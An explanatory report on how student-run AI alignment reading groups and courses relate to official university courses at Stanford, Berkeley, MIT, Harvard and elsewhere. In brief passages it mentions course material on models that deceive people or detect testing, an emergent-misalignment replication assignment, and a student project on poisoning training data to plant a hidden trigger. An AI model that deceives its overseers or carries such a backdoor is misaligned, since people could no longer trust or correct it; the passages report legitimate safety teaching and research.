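# How student-taught AI alignment courses become official university courses

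## What counts as an official course, and how to tell where it came from

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and regulation, and most course titles use the wider term. The problem arises because developers train a system to score well on some measure of success, and the system can do so in ways nobody wanted. Alignment researchers try to infer people's goals from their behaviour and feedback, study what happens inside trained models, and look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check.

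Much of the early work on AI alignment appeared on internet forums, outside mainstream academia, so students often encountered the subject before any professor at their university taught it. Since about 2022, many students have organised the teaching themselves. Some of their universities now also have an official course, with a professor and a course number. It is often hard to tell whether the students' course led to the official one, partly because people use "course" for arrangements of very different standing.

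### How students teach alignment

The simplest arrangement is a reading group, whose members meet each week to discuss papers and earn no credit. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes a group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students that began this way and grew into two large student organisations. MIT AI Alignment's introductory programme, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), consists of eight weeks of discussion in small sections, with no work outside the meetings.

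A non-credit fellowship adds applications, fixed cohorts and a common syllabus. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, reports that Georgia Tech's student-run AI Safety Initiative received more than 160 applications in 2024–25 and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Each cohort met for ninety minutes a week over six weeks. By April 2026, more than 70 students were taking part each semester, according to Georgia Tech.

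A student-taught course is any course that students plan and lead, with or without academic credit. To offer credit, students generally need a faculty sponsor, a professor who is formally responsible for the course but doesn't teach it. They also need an instructor of record, whom the university holds responsible for teaching and grades. Under the rules in Stanford's *Student Initiated Courses*, undergraduates cannot be the instructor of record, so the sponsor or someone else eligible for a teaching appointment takes that role. These Stanford courses carry one or two units and admit at most 20 students. A program can reach more students without offering credit, as Georgia Tech's fellowship did when it took in about five or six times that number in a year.

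A course is official if it carries credit and a department lists it under its own number and appoints its teacher. Publicity from a department does not make a course official. For example, Purdue University's *AI Safety Purdue Hosting 8-week course, "Intro to AI Safety Seminar"* (2026), a notice on the computer science department's website, advertises a seminar led by senior members of a student club. At Stanford, the course number is a clue to a course's origin, since every student-initiated course has a number below 100 followed by the letters SI.

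### The steps from reading group to programme

The table lists the usual steps upward. A course can skip some of them, and a professor can start at the special-topics step even if no student course came first.

| Step | What it secures | Who can end the course |
|---|---|---|
| Reading group or non-credit fellowship | A regular meeting and a body of interested students | The organisers, simply by leaving |
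| Credited student-taught course with a faculty sponsor | Credit, and a professor who answers for quality | The organisers, the sponsor or the department, each acting alone |
| Special-topics course | A teacher whom the department appoints | The teacher, by choosing another topic; the department, by not scheduling it |
| Permanent catalogue entry | A number and description that outlast one teacher | The department, by leaving the course unscheduled; the body that controls the catalogue, by deleting it |
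| Place in a degree | Steadier enrolment, because the course counts towards a qualification | Those who set the degree's requirements |
| Faculty post or centre | Staff whose job includes the teaching | The university or an outside funder, when the post or the money ends |

Even with a sponsor, a student course is often approved for only one term at a time, so a course that has run for six terms may have needed six separate approvals. Sponsoring departments at UC Berkeley must complete the *Course Proposal Form for Student-Facilitated Courses* (2024) every semester. Under Dartmouth's *Student-Initiated Seminars*, the responsible committee approves a seminar "for a single offering".

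A special-topics course runs under a general-purpose number, which lets a department offer new content without creating a permanent entry. Princeton appears to have offered AI Safety & Alignment this way twice. Hazan's *Teaching* lists it as COS 597Q in autumn 2023. COS 597D was a course on control theory, so the number 597 evidently covers whatever a professor wishes to teach. In spring 2025, Peter Henderson taught a course with the same title under the number COS 598A, according to Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025). The subject continued under a new teacher because a second professor was interested in it, and nothing in the numbering suggests that the department had committed to it.

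A course with a permanent catalogue entry has its own number and description, and the department can offer it again no matter who teaches it. But the course can stay in the catalogue for years without being taught if the only person willing to teach it leaves.

Above that step, the course becomes part of a larger programme or centre. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) carries six credit points and is for master's students in machine learning, computer science and related fields. The lectures in the University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* are open to all Oxford students, but the organisers reserve the laboratory sessions for one doctoral training programme, which guarantees the course a core of participants. A centre can bring many courses together, but a long list may overstate how much alignment teaching there is. The Stanford Center for AI Safety includes courses on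 robot autonomy and on decision making under uncertainty, both of which an engineering department could well teach even if the field of alignment did not exist.

### Conversion, parallel courses and discontinued courses

Conversion means that a student-taught course or reading group was followed by an official course, and that there is evidence the first contributed to the second. A parallel course is a student-taught course that continues alongside official teaching without being absorbed into it. A discontinued course is one that has stopped running. The same course can fit all three descriptions at different times.

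Four students start a reading group in 2022 and turn it into a one-unit seminar a year later, with a professor as faculty sponsor. In 2024 the professor builds a special-topics course on their syllabus and thanks them on the course page. This new course is a conversion. The students keep running their seminar for first-years who lack the mathematics for the professor's version, so in 2025 the seminar is a parallel course. In 2026 the last organiser graduates without a handover (the transfer of teaching, materials and contacts to successors), and nobody applies to run the seminar. The seminar is then a discontinued course, while the professor's course continues.

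Somebody who surveyed that university in 2025 would report a success and a healthy student group, while somebody who looked only at the seminar in 2027 would report a failure. Any claim about what became of a student course therefore needs to include a date and specify which of the two courses it is about.

### A test for conversion

Evidence that a student-taught course became an official one varies in strength. Stanford is a good test case because it had a credited student seminar and then an official course within about a year.

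Order in time is the weakest evidence of where a course came from. In September 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, advertised a student-led seminar on AI safety that counted for credit, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). By July 2023 Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow, was announcing that a new postdoctoral researcher would teach alignment in the computer science department. So the students came first, at least with a course devoted to the subject. But Stanford faculty were teaching about AI risk before the student seminar. Edwards and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, had been developing a first-year class on human extinction since 2018, and advanced AI was one of the four threats it covered.

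People who appear in both courses are better evidence, especially when a student organiser becomes the teacher or a teaching assistant of the official course and carries knowledge directly from one to the other. In France, the Turing Seminar brought a teacher from a student-founded group into a department. The link at Stanford is less direct. Max Lamparth, the postdoctoral researcher who created the official course, CS120, worked under the guidance of Edwards, Luby and the computer scientist Clark Barrett, according to Stanford's *Max Lamparth*. Edwards and Luby had also launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which sponsored a student group in the field. The two professors therefore had ties to both efforts, and may have passed on what the students had learned or backed two separate projects because both interested them.

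Materials carried over from a student course can be strong evidence of an official course's origin only if they are distinctive. Student groups at different universities share public curricula. Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* describes a plan to put most Stanford participants through one called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and Georgia Tech's organisers condensed their fellowship from a course by BlueDot Impact, an outside training organisation. An official syllabus may therefore resemble a student one because both draw on the same reading lists. Copied exercises, a borrowed week-by-week plan or an acknowledgement of the students' notes would be much stronger evidence. Stanford's (2024) CS120 syllabus covers human preferences, robustness, interpretability and the supervision of advanced systems, but nearly any introduction to the field would include these topics, so sharing them with a student course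 is weak evidence that CS120 grew out of it.

A statement by the professor or the department that the student course led to the official one is the best single piece of evidence, particularly if it dates from the time of the decision. Organisers' statements deserve more caution, because a group that reports to funders has a reason to claim credit for the official course. In the Anchorage Daily News article, Edwards did not say that the student course led to the new one. He spoke of growing interest among the faculty and stressed that the new course would differ from what came before. It "will be a regular Stanford class", he said, and neither students nor outside experts will teach it.

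Finally, an official course is not a conversion if it would probably have appeared without the students at about the same time and in much the same form. Students need not be the only cause. If they brought the course forward by two years, or persuaded a professor to spend half of it on alignment, it is fair to call it a conversion.

A reasonable rule is to call a conversion established when a professor or department attests to it and either people or distinctive materials confirm the account. It is probable when people or materials carry over from the student course and the department had shown little interest before. It is unproven when the only evidence is that the student course came first. Stanford's case is unproven by this rule, even though the official course followed soon after the student one and involved some of the same professors.

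### Why "students first, course later" is weak evidence

Official courses were rare until recently. The teacher of a graduate alignment course in winter 2024 estimated that it was the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course, and that all but one of the others had appeared in the previous six months. That was one person's count, and it depends on what qualifies as a regular course or a major university. Still, the timing suggests that ChatGPT may have contributed, since courses that began in autumn 2023 were the first for which departments had a full planning cycle after OpenAI released it in November 2022.

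By 2025 and 2026 such courses were much easier to find. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* describes the course Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment* ran in the winter quarter of 2026. MIT's *AI Alignment* combines political theory with computer science, and Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety* is a shared graduate course. These examples show that faculty teaching had spread well beyond a handful of departments, though they are not a complete count and can't be used to estimate a growth rate.

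Three courses from these years are worth comparing for signs of a student origin. In Henderson's Princeton seminar, students debated research papers as if reviewing them for a conference, and the final weeks covered governance and economics. UC San Diego's *Safety in Generative AI* (2025), taught by Yu-Xiang Wang, concentrated on attacks, privacy and watermarking AI output, with one session on existential threats. In UMass Amherst's *AI Alignment* (2026), a three-credit course, Scott Niekum began with how machines learn from human demonstrations and only later reached deception and the oversight of more capable systems. Five Colleges' *AI Alignment* (2026) lists the UMass Amherst course again for autumn 2026, with the same number and teacher.

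None of the three professors mentions a student-taught predecessor on the course page. Wang does thank a company there for giving the class access to its software, and could have credited students in the same place. But professors seldom put a course's history on its syllabus, so the omission doesn't rule out a student contribution. The content of the courses is more informative. Adversarial attacks, privacy and learning from demonstrations are established topics in machine learning, and a professor who already works on them can create a safety course without help from a reading group.

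Student groups were spreading over the same period. The Anchorage Daily News counted about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe where AI safety groups had appeared in the year and a half to July 2023. The groups and the official courses had some of the same causes, including the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from well-known researchers. When many universities get a student group early and many later add an official course, most of those courses will follow a student group, whether or not the students had any influence.

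As an invented example, suppose that one official course in five grew out of student teaching, and that 80 per cent of the others also had a student group on campus beforehand. Learning that a student group came before a course then raises the probability of conversion from 20 to about 24 per cent. If a professor's written acknowledgement of the student course exists for half of the real conversions and 2 per cent of the other courses, finding one raises the probability from 20 to about 86 per cent.

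When an official course follows a student-taught one, the order is stronger evidence of student influence if the faculty had shown no interest before. Yixiong and Parv wrote that Georgia Tech's group had long struggled to find research mentors because no professors were actively interested in the topic. An official course there soon afterwards would have been harder to explain without the students. But by the summer of 2025, Georgia Tech faculty were mentoring the group's research projects. A professor who proposed a course after that might have been responding to the students, to the news or to their own research programme. Dated proposals and correspondence could distinguish these explanations, so organisers who want their part in a course to be visible later have reason to keep them.

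## Student courses that stayed outside departments, and whether to seek official status

Before they approach any professor, organisers who have run an alignment course for a year or two need to decide whether to try to make it an official course or keep running it themselves in parallel. Some universities also let students keep teaching while participants earn credit. Students at UC Berkeley have taught AI safety under such a scheme.

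### The student-taught course at Berkeley

Intro to AI Safety is a course in Berkeley's DeCal (Democratic Education at Cal) programme, in which students teach one another for credit. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), a survey of AI safety teaching in several countries, describes it as an accessible introduction with readings, written reflections and two or three small coding projects. The survey classes the technical practice in both this course and Stanford's CS120 as required and substantive. These ratings are based on syllabi and course pages, so they reflect what the organisers planned and may not match what happened in class.

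The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, also called the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), runs the DeCal alongside a research programme. Phan and colleagues cite a course page from 2024, which is the earliest firm date for the DeCal. Neither they nor the student group gives the first term, the number of terms since, the faculty sponsor, the units or the enrolment. BASIS was active in early 2026, when it held a policy hackathon with an online round in January and a final in Berkeley at the end of February, but that doesn't prove anyone was still teaching the DeCal.

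DeCals, UC Berkeley's student-taught courses, can run under the number 198, which the university uses for organised group study by more advanced undergraduates (98 is the lower-level equivalent). According to Berkeley's *Academic Policies* for 2022–23, the supervising instructor submits a written proposal covering the subject, teaching methods, units and assessment, and the department chair must approve each section. The campus committee on courses receives a copy only for information, so the organisers need to convince one instructor and one chair.

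Participants earn modest credit. They are graded pass/fail and can take at most four units a semester across all of Berkeley's group-study, field-study and independent-study course numbers, with no more than 16 counting towards a degree. One unit represents three hours of work a week, so a two-unit DeCal takes six hours a week and uses half of a student's allowance for the semester.

Student-taught courses can continue through many generations of students if they are attached to a lasting project. The Berkeley Fiction Review, a student-run literary journal founded in 1981, had its own two-unit DeCal in the English department in spring 2026, with room for 50 students, according to a UC Berkeley course list (2026). The journal has to publish an issue every year, which gives each set of editors a reason to recruit the next. An introductory course on AI safety has no such deadline, so its organisers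 might skip a semester without anyone outside the group noticing.

### Faculty teaching at Berkeley

Berkeley faculty have also taught alignment-related material themselves. In spring 2026 the statistician Will Fithian, the philosopher Wes Holliday and a doctoral student organised a graduate reading group, UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), on what researchers can learn from the inner workings of trained models. The group met for ninety minutes a week to discuss one or two papers. A limited number of students could earn two units through a statistics course number if they attended regularly and completed a group project. Fithian and Holliday also organise Berkeley AI Risk, a community of faculty and students with a speaker series and another reading group.

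Fithian and Holliday don't mention the student DeCal in describing either one, and the reading group had a different audience. They designed it for people already comfortable with technical machine-learning papers, whereas the DeCal is for newcomers. A second candidate is a graduate class called Foundations of Beneficial AI (CS 294-166), which appears in *Coursework*, a Berkeley student's list of classes. The list also has classes on social change and human behaviour under the number 294, so this was evidently a special-topics course. The list doesn't give the course's teacher or date, so it could have come before or after the DeCal.

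On this evidence, the DeCal was a parallel course, and there is no sign that a faculty course grew out of it. Fithian and Holliday chose a reading group with optional credit, though they could presumably have proposed a full course. This lighter format may suit a fast-moving subject even when faculty are willing to teach it.

### Two alignment courses at MIT

MIT's student reading group and its official subject on alignment have little in common beyond a word in their titles. The reading group runs for eight weeks, has no homework, and was still running in summer 2026. The MIT AI Alignment curriculum for that summer starts with the basics of machine learning and trends in what AI systems can do. It then covers how developers specify the wrong goals and how trained models can come to deceive people. Later sessions cover what could go wrong on a large scale, how to supervise systems that people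 don't trust, and how to study the inner workings of models. The last sessions are on policy and careers in the field.

MIT's official subject, *AI Alignment: Moral, Political and Computational Foundations*, is a 12-unit undergraduate class that takes about 12 hours of work a week. Bernardo Zacka, a political scientist, teaches it with Bailey Flanigan, who works in both political science and computing. Students compare how bureaucracies and AI systems make decisions, and examine what values are and what counts as fair. They also study technical methods for finding out what people want, and ask how well the results reflect people's considered judgments. They complete problem sets, short response papers and a research project.

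The reading group mostly asks why a system might fail to do what its designers intend, while Zacka and Flanigan, who teach the official subject, ask whose values the system should follow and how anyone could find out what those values are. The two overlap where the reading group discusses the gap between what people want and what they manage to specify, but a student who took both would repeat little. The official subject offers credit, graded practice and two teachers with research expertise. The reading group covers deception, interpretability and loss of control, which the official subject's description does not mention, and a student can join it without giving up a timetable slot.

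No link between the student group and the official subject is documented. The official description doesn't mention the students, and neither of the group's 2026 curricula mentions the subject. The content also suggests that the subject didn't grow out of the student reading group, since its topics belong to political theory and the study of collective decisions, and the two teachers would have had reason to start it on their own. The S in its numbers, 6.S051 and 17.S917, marks it as a special subject, MIT's version of a special-topics course, so it doesn't yet have a permanent catalogue entry.

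MIT students who want a graded course closer to the reading group's material can cross-register at Harvard. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (Windows on Theory, 2025), Boaz Barak invited students from both universities to his autumn course, but they had to submit a first homework to apply for a seat. The reading group is therefore still easier for a beginner to join, even with two official courses available.

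### A first year at British Columbia

Lucy and Josh, two undergraduates about to enter their final year, decided to start UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver after attending a workshop in May 2024. They hoped to get one to three students excited about the field. More than 50 people came to their launch event, and more than 50 took part in their programmes over the year. The technical introduction received 58 applications in its first term, and they accepted 32. By the end of the year the leadership team had grown to 12.

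Josh was less satisfied with the course's effect on careers. He had expected strong arguments about AI risk to persuade many participants to work on it, because students often give little thought to their choice of career. In the first and last sessions of the first term's introduction, participants anonymously rated their intention to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The answers changed little. The first survey had 22 responses and the second had 16. People who had lost interest were probably the least likely to take the second survey, so even a small rise may overstate the effect.

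About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and Lucy and Josh guess that the group influenced at least a few of those decisions. They can't say how many would have entered the field anyway. They conclude that organising a group doesn't reliably change participants' career plans, though it was a good way for them to enter the field themselves. A university course might be no better at changing career plans, and the British Columbia figures don't show what academic credit would have added.

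Lucy and Josh report no attempt to set up a credited course. They tried to interest professors through networking events, personal connections and a few cold emails, but found it difficult. They blame a lack of time and a lack of faculty whose interests clearly matched theirs. The British Columbia programme was the students' own, but a reader could mistake it for an official university course. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, a directory from the French Center for AI Safety, lists both a completed "UBC course" that used the centre's textbook and a master's course at two French universities.

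### What changes with official status

A group that doesn't want credit can start within months. Lucy and Josh went from the workshop in May to their first reading sessions in October. They chose not to register as an official student club, to avoid the paperwork, and then struggled all year to book rooms that a registered club could have booked easily. A DeCal takes more preparation because a professor and a chair must agree to it every semester. Students have little control over when an official course starts, since that depends on when a professor is free and how far ahead the department plans its teaching.

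Student groups can also revise their material quickly. Between spring and summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment rewrote much of its session on interpretability and testing. It replaced general material on measuring what models can do and on auditing them with a new interpretability technique and the problem of models that recognise when somebody is testing them. But official courses can be nearly as flexible. The autumn 2025 version of CS120 allowed changes to the readings up to 14 days in advance and brought in guest speakers from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanford, 2025). Handing a course to a professor probably affects its scope more than how up to date it is, because the professor will decide what the course is about. MIT's official subject, for example, is far from what a student group would have taught.

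The largest practical difference may be how much work participants do. At British Columbia, Lucy and Josh offered an optional project during the reading break. Several participants expressed interest, but none did one. They tried again with a short hackathon in the week before final exams, and only two people came. Participants in a separate technical skills programme met on Thursdays from five to nine in the evening, already tired from a week of lectures. Most got halfway through the first chapter of a standard curriculum, while groups elsewhere that met for twice as many hours typically got about a chapter further.

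Credit gives students a reason to make time during the day for a course like CS120, which has weekly quizzes, mandatory attendance and a final project worth a third of the grade. Very keen students will accept a heavy load without taking a course. Most of the research projects listed in BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) called for at least eight to ten hours a week, about as much as a three-unit course at Berkeley. But those students are a small, selected group, and each had to convince a research mentor. CeSIA offers certificates to participants who attend at least 80 per cent of the sessions, do the reading and submit a project. A certificate doesn't need a department's approval, but it doesn't count towards a degree.

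Credit also helps a course reach students who wouldn't spend their free time on the subject. Fourteen of the students who evaluated Barak's Harvard course said they enrolled partly because it met a requirement of their department or major. A voluntary group can't offer that incentive, but it can still reach people who don't share its founders' views. At British Columbia, members who wanted to discuss present-day harms consistently outnumbered those worried mainly about extinction. Official courses can also be hard to join, because they may limit seats or expect technical preparation.

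Organisers can have a lighter workload outside the department. The doctoral student who led the technical skills programme at British Columbia found that it took less time than the teaching assistant work they would otherwise have done. Preparing the group's weekly policy discussion took two to four hours, and about five people attended on average. A department would probably not pay for that much preparation for so few people, but a volunteer who wants to learn the material may find it worthwhile.

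### The case for independence

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is the best example of a group that has done well without becoming a department's course. Students run it with the help of a few faculty advisers. Georgia Tech presents this as an advantage because students can pursue uncertain research that would be hard to fund through an academic lab. Members published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years, and one doctoral student recruits so many undergraduate researchers from the group that he thinks of it as "a third lab". This account comes from the university's own news service and doesn't cover failed projects. Even so, the group has continued to run its large fellowship since its founder left.

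A student group can put a beginner in a reading group, send a more experienced member to a research mentor and run a policy event for both. A semester-long introductory course could hardly do all of this, because it has to fit its teaching into fixed hours and assess everyone by the same standard. Organisers who spend a year pursuing official approval may have less time for the activities that made the group useful.

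But independence from departments has often meant relying on a single funder. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, records a $227,000 grant to UC Berkeley to support BASIS. In October 2024 the Harvard and MIT student groups received $1.17 million for operating costs, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended both grants and also funded the British Columbia group, which spent most of its budget on food. The groups have separate organisers, but a change in Open Philanthropy's priorities would affect all four campuses, whereas a department that cut a course would affect only its own.

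### Courses that stopped

The public record is sparse and contains no clear case of an alignment course that ran for a time and then closed for a stated reason, though such courses very likely exist. Berkeley's DeCal may be one, since there is no firm evidence that it ran after 2024, but it may equally have run every semester since.

The closest thing to a record of failure comes from smaller activities that organisers gave up on. Lucy and Josh blamed the poor response to their projects on bad timing and a lack of mentors, and planned for their successors to make a project compulsory. Their fortnightly round-table discussions drew six to nine people, whose views differed so much that it was hard to maintain a shared understanding. They now recommend social events instead. These explanations are useful, but they come from a group that was doing well overall and had a reason to write about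 its year.

Organisers whose course collapsed after one semester have much less reason to publish an account of it. Suppose that 20 student courses begin in the same year and eight are still running three years later. If half of the surviving courses publish an account and only one of the 12 failed courses does, a reader will find four successes and one failure, which suggests a survival rate of 80 per cent when the real rate is 40 per cent.

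Directories can also hide failures. CeSIA marks each course as either "active" or "completed", so a course that ran once and lost its organisers has the same label as one that met all its goals. Failed attempts to gain official status are probably even harder to find, because a failed course may at least leave a syllabus or a sign-up page, while a proposal that a chair rejected in a private meeting leaves no public record. Organisers who judge their own chances from published success stories may therefore be too optimistic.

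Old class schedules can show when a course disappeared. Berkeley's schedule has a separate entry for each DeCal section, so someone could search it semester by semester. Only the organisers, the sponsor or the chair could explain why the course disappeared.

### When each choice is better

Official status is worth pursuing if a professor already wants to teach something close to the students' syllabus. It also makes sense if participants like the subject but keep dropping the harder work for lack of time, because credit addresses that problem. If they drop it for lack of interest, credit may just attract people who need the units. A group that mainly wants to reach students outside its own circle has a strong reason to seek a place in the degree requirements, even if it must accept a syllabus with less on catastrophic risk than it would like.

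A group should stay independent if no suitable professor is interested, or if the only interested professor would teach a different subject. It should also stay independent while the organisers are still changing the syllabus every few weeks, or if its best results come from research projects and mentoring. An independent group does need successors to its organisers. Lucy and Josh knew from the start that they would graduate within the year and still found it hard to recruit replacements. If nobody is ready to take over, official status can keep the course going, but only if a professor will teach it.

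Where a university gives credit for student-taught courses, most groups should probably try that first. They need little more than a willing sponsor and a chair's approval, and they can let the course lapse after a semester if it doesn't suit them. A course for credit also shows a department that students will do graded or pass-fail work in the subject. At universities without such a scheme, a group with enough organisers can keep its introductory programme going while encouraging a professor to offer a more advanced course.

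## Persuading a professor to teach the course

A professor may agree that AI alignment matters and still decline to teach it, because a new course takes months to prepare and usually displaces something else. Organisers have a better chance of persuading a professor if they know what the professor would be giving up and can take over some of the work.

### What a professor weighs

Professors usually have to teach a fixed number of courses a year. An alignment course either replaces one of those courses or is extra, unpaid work. The easiest professor to persuade is therefore one who already teaches a seminar whose topic changes from year to year, because they can make alignment the topic without adding to their teaching load.

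Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who teaches Harvard's AI safety course, CS 2881R, seems to have been in this position. The official evaluation by Harvard (2025) titles the course "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety". Barak's earlier seminar, *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning*, was also called Topics in the Foundations of Machine Learning. Before the safety course began, Barak wrote in a post, *Call for suggestions*, that he expected to keep roughly the format of his deep learning course.

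A professor will also ask how well the subject fits their research. Aaron Roth's autumn 2026 course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, shows how closely a syllabus can match its teacher's expertise. It treats training on human feedback partly as a voting problem. People who rate a model's answers often disagree, so a developer has to combine their preferences, and under Arrow's impossibility theorem no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Other topics include calibrated prediction, persuasion and competition between AI systems. Most of this is game theory and learning theory, which a theorist is well prepared to teach. A general introduction to catastrophic risk would be much harder for the same professor to prepare.

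Barak's field is computational complexity, which includes the study of how a weak computer can check the work of a powerful one. This resembles the problem of supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisors. But when a commenter suggested theoretical material along these lines, Barak replied that he planned to keep the course very empirical. He likes to learn something from every course he teaches, and wanted an excuse to work through recent research. Organisers should find out what a professor would like to learn as well as what they already know.

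Preparation time matters more to some professors than to others. Barak wrote that he has never been able to teach from someone else's material and has often ended up writing a textbook. A professor like that will at most take ideas from a finished student syllabus. Others will welcome a head start, and they now have more material to work from than Barak did. Fields Academy refers students to lecture notes by Barak, Roger Grosse at Toronto and Lionel Levine at Cornell. Barak's syllabus and recordings of most of the 2025 lectures are also public.

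A machine learning specialist may also worry about knowing less of the alignment literature than the students asking for the course, but help is available. When Barak said publicly that he was still unsure of the content, Elad Hazan, who had taught the subject at Princeton, offered his slides. Someone who taught AI safety in a philosophy department suggested readings, and an applicant for the course listed ten papers.

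### Proof of demand and a tested syllabus

The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment began as about 15 students reading papers together. In autumn 2022 they ran an introductory fellowship that drew more than 230 applicants, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. They enrolled about 130 applicants in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote up the semester.

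The 60 people who attended for two months should matter most to a professor as evidence of interest, since applying to a free fellowship takes only a few minutes. Organisers who mention only the 230 applicants will look careless when the professor asks how many stayed. They should also say how they recruited. The Harvard and MIT groups advertised on the mailing lists and Slack channels of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem, so they attracted people much like those who might enrol in a graduate course.

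The groups started from the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and expanded its seven weekly 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings so that participants could do the reading during the meetings. If sections that met early in the week got little out of a reading, the organisers tried to replace it before the later sections met. They sometimes compared readings by giving different ones to different sections. Many participants liked the recent work on interpretability best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had dropped out.

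A page of notes on which readings worked, which failed and where people lost interest is probably more useful to a professor than a polished syllabus. A professor who teaches one section once a year would need a long time to learn this alone, and one who insists on writing their own syllabus can still use the notes. The notes should also say who led the discussions. All but one of the Harvard and MIT facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were doctoral students. A reading that worked for them might not work for a second-year undergraduate leading a group for the first time.

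### The first year of CS 2881R

For the autumn 2025 course, 274 people filled in an interest form. Barak explained on Windows on Theory that he capped places because computing power was limited and he wanted to keep discussion manageable. The entrance assignment, Homework Zero, was due on 4 August, a month before the first lecture. The staff considered each applicant's score, interest and background, and about 70 students took the course.

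Homework Zero asked applicants to replicate an experiment on emergent misalignment. Researchers had trained a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and found that it then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A student who completes such a task over the summer is very likely to turn up in September. A student group could set its members a smaller replication and tell the professor how many finish it.

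*CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) describes a graduate course for students who were comfortable with proofs and probability and could train a basic neural network. The course had 13 weekly sessions of two and three-quarter hours, and attendance was compulsory. Students commented on the readings online before each session, and in most weeks a few of them presented a small experiment.

At the first session a student, Valerio Pepe, presented an experiment on whether emergent misalignment also works in reverse, so that training a model on good answers in one field improves its alignment in another. Pepe trained a small model on careful answers to 6,000 bioethics questions and tested it on environmental policy. Its alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, according to Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the class. The grader was another copy of the same small model, so this is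 weak evidence for a general effect. The experiment still gave students a research question to argue about in the first week.

For the midterm, students recreated a result from one of five papers and added a small twist. The final project could be a longer replication or original research, and Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists 19 final projects. One team trained 175 models to measure how much training data must be tampered with to plant a hidden trigger. The trigger worked half the time once the share reached about 3.6 per cent. Students also published 11 posts about their work on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers often write. LessWrong's *CS 2881r* (2025) collects posts from the class.

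Of the 65 students whom Harvard invited to evaluate the course, 44 responded and 35 gave an overall rating. Their average was 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department. The other 30 students would have had to average about 3.5 to bring the course down to the department's level. Of the 32 students who answered a question about their future plans, 18 said the course had affected their plans "quite a bit" or "very much so". A separate, informal questionnaire got 21 responses from 69 students, and the responses were similarly positive. The students had competed for a place, so a professor elsewhere shouldn't expect the same figures from a class that anyone can join.

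The students averaged about five and a half hours of work a week outside class. Several wanted more technical material, and one complained that the course treated the AI industry's safety research "as gospel" and left too little time to challenge it. Others praised the range of views. After four lectures, Barak himself worried in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that students learn less when a class becomes too philosophical. He had planned for 80 per cent of the course to be technical.

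### Teaching assistants, assignments and speakers

Barak had four teaching fellows, Harvard's term for teaching assistants. The head teaching fellow, Roy Rinberg, has warned anyone who wants to copy the course that he spent a lot of time on it and that it needs staff willing to do the same. He gave no total, but every project group had to meet a teaching fellow, most chose him, and he had to strictly limit meetings to thirty minutes. He also compiled a long list of project ideas, though only about five groups used one. He expects later versions to take less work because the structure now exists.

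Student comments support the warning. One student wrote that a single hardworking teaching fellow had devised the assignments while Barak and the other fellows were "rather tuned-out", though others described Barak as engaged and approachable. Students rated the course as a whole well above the department's average, but they rated the feedback on their work slightly below it, at 3.59. Barak's rating for availability outside class was also below average.

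An offer to "help with teaching" is too vague. The organisers should name people who are eligible for the job and say how many hours each can give. In a class with 20 project groups, one half-hour meeting with each group takes ten hours, and reading the groups' final papers at 45 minutes each takes another 15. The professor and two assistants can manage this work together, but one volunteer with exams in the same fortnight may not cope.

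Student organisers can prepare assignments before a professor commits. Rinberg recommends tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, such as recreating the main figure from a paper. Organisers can choose a paper, confirm that the experiment runs on cheap hardware, record what it costs and write a marking scheme. At Harvard, students complained that marking criteria and project instructions came too late. Rinberg agreed, and would start the final projects before November next time.

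The professor will also want to know who pays for computing. Barak reimbursed up to $40 for Homework Zero, about $50 per group for the midterm assignment and about $500 per final project. At $500 each, the nineteen final projects would have cost $9,500, but most groups spent much less. One grantmaker has offered to help with the administrative costs of similar courses elsewhere.

Guest speakers were one of the most popular parts of the course, and Barak is unusually well placed to find them. By late September 2025 he had confirmed seven from outside OpenAI, where he works part-time. Rinberg thinks a very similar course could succeed with less famous guests. A commenter told Barak that cold emails often work in this field, and students can send them as well as a professor can. Barak wanted each lecture to build on what students had already seen, rather than a series of ready-made talks, so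 organisers should suggest a speaker for a particular week, with a topic and a reading. Speakers can also present remotely. Barak found that this worked better than he had feared, because the students were together in one room and he could carry a microphone to anyone with a question.

Rinberg doubts that the course would have gone as well if it had been for undergraduates, since it relied on students who wanted to learn and could cope with loose instructions. Some undergraduates did well in it, but they had all gone through the same selection process as the other students.

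### The second year

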